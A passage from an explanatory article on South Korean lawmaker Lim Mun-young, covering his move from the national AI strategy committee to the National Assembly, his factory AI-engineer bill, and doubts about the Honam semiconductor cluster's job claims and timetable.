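Party leaders chose Lim as their candidate through a "strategic nomination", without holding a primary. Analysts cited by Herald Business thought the party saw him as the right person to connect the Lee government's policies with Gwangju's future. He was a native of the city and, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lim Munyoung Wins Gwangsan B... AI Expert Enters National Assembly*, had advised Lee before taking his Gyeonggi posts, when Lee was mayor of Seongnam.

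Gwangju is a Democratic stronghold, so the nomination probably mattered more than the campaign. Lim won by more than 46 percentage points:

| Candidate | Party | Share of vote |
|---|---|---|
| Lim Mun-young | Democratic Party | 62.85% |
| Bae Su-jin | Rebuilding Korea Party | 16.24% |
| An Tae-uk | People Power Party | 7.96% |
| Jeon Ju-yeon | Progressive Party | 6.80% |
| Shin Ji-hye | Basic Income Party | 3.24% |
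| Gu Bon-gi | Independent | 2.89% |

He campaigned on AI and semiconductors. He promised to attract global companies, cluster data centres in the area, build a power grid for firms committed to using only renewable electricity, and make Gwangju a centre for self-driving cars and smart factories. After the result he admitted he had entered the race late and had much to learn, but said he would use his experience as an AI strategist to lead the region's industrial transformation.

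That explains his aims for Gwangju, but not why he gave up a national post after eight months. The party recruited him, which suggests that the move was at least partly its idea. Lim took his oath on 5 June with 13 other new members. He told the Assembly that the whole country would have a new future if the merged city prospered as a model of industrial change, according to Song Ji-won (2026), in *보선 당선 14인 국회 등원..與 "정부 성공 뒷받침" 野 "입법 독주 막겠다"*.

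### The gap he left behind

Lim's departure mattered more because Ha Jung-woo, the president's AI secretary, had also left to run for the Assembly, a race he lost. The government was now without two of the three people who had run its AI policy, and the third, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, took on Lim's duties as well.

On 14 May, two days after Lim left, the committee announced that Bae would stand in. He was a good choice in that he had run an AI laboratory, understood what companies needed and already knew the committee's work. But his ministry was also responsible for research funding, telecommunications, the postal service and cybersecurity, and an industry official told Digital Today that people in the field "cannot help but worry".

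The arrangement also weakened the committee as a check on ministries. Bae's ministry led more than a third of the Action Plan, so he was now overseeing reviews of his own officials' work.

The government took all summer to find permanent replacements. On 17 June Jang Yu-mi (2026), in *AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다*, reported that it had chosen Lee Ki-hyuk of Amazon Web Services as AI secretary and that Ha would become minister for small businesses, but neither appointment followed. On 30 August Ha was given Lim's old post instead, taking office the next day, and Lee Hae-min became AI secretary. In Jang's *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, ZDNet Korea presented these appointments as the end of the vacuum in the government's AI team.

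Ha said that many issues had piled up during a "four-month leadership vacuum", according to Money Today's *'Second Term of the National AI Strategy Committee' Lee Jae-myung*, a machine-translated article that mistakenly gives Ha the president's name. Only 110 days, or just over three and a half months, passed between Lim's departure and Ha's appointment, and Bae covered the post for nearly all of that time. Four months better fits Ha's own absence, which means he had helped to create the gap he described. Money Today's *Newly appointed Vice Chairman Ha Jeong-woo of the AI Strategy Committee* dates his run for office to April and also puts his time away at four months.

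The committee kept working during this time, and Digital Today reported when Bae took over that its steering committee would keep to its usual schedule. But after meeting on 25 February, the full committee did not meet again until 6 November, when the Electronic Times reported on its third plenary. The vacancy can't explain all of that delay, because Lim was still in office for the first eleven weeks and Ha had been back for almost ten weeks when the committee met again.

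Lim left just as ministries began to carry out the Action Plan, when it most needed a full-time coordinator. Ha made a similar point in September, when he said that consistent policy was very important because the years to 2030 were a "golden time" for AI (Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*). That argument counts against Ha's own candidacy as much as Lim's. In Lim's defence, the plenary had already approved the plan, so the design work was finished, and he could also help from the Assembly, since parts of the plan need new laws.

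Ha has kept the Action Plan but is changing how the committee works. He wants to organise it around projects with clear results, including some that involve several subcommittees. The committee's priorities are now three "mega projects", in semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres, and seven smaller "SEED" projects. He is also continuing work on AI legislation that was on the agenda at Bae's first meeting. At the November plenary he said the committee would set a direction, centred on the AI Basic Act, for ministries to follow when they write or amend their own laws.

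### A bill to put AI engineers in factories

Lim's first bill addresses a problem he knew from the committee, that small manufacturers often can't find anyone to help them use AI. Edaily's *임문영 1호 법안 'K-FDE'…청년 AI 전문인력 제조업 현장 배치* (2026) reported the proposal on 14 August. FDE stands for "forward-deployed engineer", a term associated with the American software company Palantir, which sends engineers to work inside its customers' organisations. Lim submitted the bill on 18 August with 15 sponsors, including himself, according to Nam Hyuk-woo's *"팔란티어 FDE 모델 벤치마킹"…임문영 의원, 산업 AI 전환 지원법 대표 발의* (2026).

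It would add an Article 18-2 to the Industrial Digital Transformation Promotion Act. An earlier amendment widened that law to cover the use of AI and changed its name with effect from 1 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Assembly adopted Bill on Partial Amendment to the Act on Promotion* records.

Under the new article, the government could place young specialists in industrial AI at small and medium-sized manufacturers. They would work beside experienced employees, many of them older, whose knowledge has never been written down. For example, a worker might know from the sound of a machine that a part is about to fail. An engineer could record the sound, match it to later failures and train a model to warn of them. The firm would keep some of that expertise after the worker retired, and the engineer would gain factory experience that is hard to get elsewhere.

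The bill would allow the state to pay all or part of the cost but would not require it to, so the size of any programme would depend on each year's budget. The bill leaves the main practical details to a presidential decree, including who counts as a specialist, which firms qualify and how they receive support. It would take effect six months after promulgation. It is unclear how far the bill has progressed since August.

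The idea is sensible, but Palantir is an imperfect model for it. Palantir's engineers install and adapt a product the company has already built, and they can call on colleagues who have solved similar problems elsewhere. A recent graduate alone in a parts factory would have much less support. The programme would need experienced supervisors and shared software, or many placements could end as small trials that nobody maintains.

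The older workers also need a reason to take part. Once a company has turned their knowledge into data, it may need fewer of them, and it will own something valuable that they helped make. The principle behind Gyeonggi's data dividend would support paying workers for their contribution, or at least protecting their jobs while they teach the system.

On 1 December Ha announced a government plan to train young AI workers in industry by linking ministries' separate projects on industrial AX and training. ZDNet Korea reported that he hoped it would reduce both youth unemployment and the shortage of AI staff. Two days later Edaily illustrated the problem with a car-parts manufacturer that wants AI to spot defects but can't find people who know production lines, and a job-seeker who has studied AI but has no experience to show an employer. The plan is close to Lim's, though that does not prove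 his bill prompted it. If ministries can start such placements under existing law, the bill's main value would be to give them a more permanent legal basis.

### His research group in the Assembly

On 26 October Lim launched a parliamentary research group called National Assembly AI Future Transition. He leads it, and another lawmaker, Kim Sung-bum, runs its research. It has 11 full members and 24 associates. Nam describes it as including both ruling and opposition parties, but he lists only the Democratic Party, the Rebuilding Korea Party and independents, not the People Power Party, the main conservative opposition. The Democratic Party can pass most laws without the conservatives, but policies that need several years of funding would be safer with their support.

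The group's two main subjects are the AI basic society and an open, "full-stack" Korean AI industry, from chips and data centres to models and services for particular industries. At the launch, Chang Byoung-tak of Seoul National University argued for using factory data to improve AI and then putting that AI back into the factories. Park Ji-yong of the Korea Institute for Advancement of Technology wanted South Korea to package its manufacturing AX and sell it abroad.

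Ha also said he had found enthusiasm in regional industry but worried that policies planned in the capital were not fully reaching it, and he asked the lawmakers for help. He said the success of AX depends on the regions, according to the Electronic Times. Lim's factory bill is one possible way to address Ha's concern. It is unclear which of the Assembly's standing committees Lim sits on, which matters for his influence because those committees do most of the detailed work on legislation.

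### The Honam semiconductor cluster

The largest project Lim has promoted since his election is a semiconductor cluster in Honam, the south-western region that includes Gwangju. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix have announced plans to invest 800 trillion won (more than $500 billion) there. According to *박선원 의원, 광주 제1전투비행단 방문…안보·산업·지역발전 과제 점검* (Han Bong-su, 2026), the government has chosen Gwangju's military airport as the site, an area of about eight square kilometres. The airport is in Gwangsan, the district that contains Lim's constituency.

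Data centres alone would have fitted Lim's earlier proposal to put computing in the provinces. Park Sun-won, another Democratic lawmaker, said the president had considered that option but decided it would not create enough jobs. Han reported him as explaining in July that chip factories employ far more people.

Critics suspected the government of pressing the companies to invest. In a radio interview on 29 June, Lim said the companies had decided for themselves. He also said the region could supply 30 gigawatts of renewable power, as *임문영 의원 "호남 반도체, 기업 자율 결정...30GW 재생에너지 공급 가능"* (Kim Seung-hyun, 2026) reports. If he meant the maximum output of solar panels and wind turbines, the usable amount would be much smaller. Solar panels in South Korea average about 15% of their maximum output over a year, so 30 gigawatts of solar would average around 4.5 gigawatts and produce nothing at night. Chip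 factories run day and night, so they would also need storage or other power stations.

A month later Lim went further, saying the cluster would create a million jobs and begin a "great leap" that would let South Korea compete with Silicon Valley (Park Seo-young, 2026, *임문영 "반도체 수요는 확장 흐름...호남 클러스터 100만 일자리 창출"*). Gwangju and South Jeolla have about 3.2 million people, so this would be nearly one job for every three residents. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix together employ fewer than 200,000 people nationwide. The figure is far too high as a forecast of factory jobs, and is plausible only if it includes construction workers, suppliers and local services, probably over decades.

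The timetable is also doubtful. The government and the city are aiming for the first chips in June 2030. At a parliamentary audit on 22 October 2026, Park Duk-heum of the People Power Party questioned Min Hyung-bae, now the mayor, about whether this was possible. Yoo Hyung-dong (2026), in *"2030년 반도체 양산 진짜 가능한가"…전남광주 국감서 '반도체' 부지·용수 문제 도마*, described three main obstacles:

- **Land:** The air force has to move first. In August the government chose Muan County as the candidate for the new base, but Muan wants Gwangju's civilian flights to move there beforehand, along with 1 trillion won in state support. Park said runway work at Muan made the early move practically impossible, and nobody had settled how to divide the cost.
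- **Water:** The cluster needs 300,000 tonnes a day. The city changed its list of dams in August and again in October. It also wants to take water that farmers now get from Naju Dam and give them river water instead, which would require their agreement.
- **Power:** Construction of the transmission line is due to start in June 2027 and finish by December 2028. After residents objected, the city agreed to put it underground, which costs more and usually takes longer.

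Min replied that the water plans were on course and that using one lane of an existing road for the cables would limit delays. He promised to finish everything on time. But supporters of the project share some of the concerns. Park Sun-won had warned in August that a delay in moving the base could hold up construction and investment. The United States also uses the base, so its military will have to be consulted.

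The defence ministry hoped to choose the new site by the end of 2026. That would leave three and a half years to build a replacement base, move the air force, clear the land, and build and equip a chip factory, which alone usually takes at least two years. June 2030 therefore looks unrealistic unless the companies can start on part of the site while the air force is still there.
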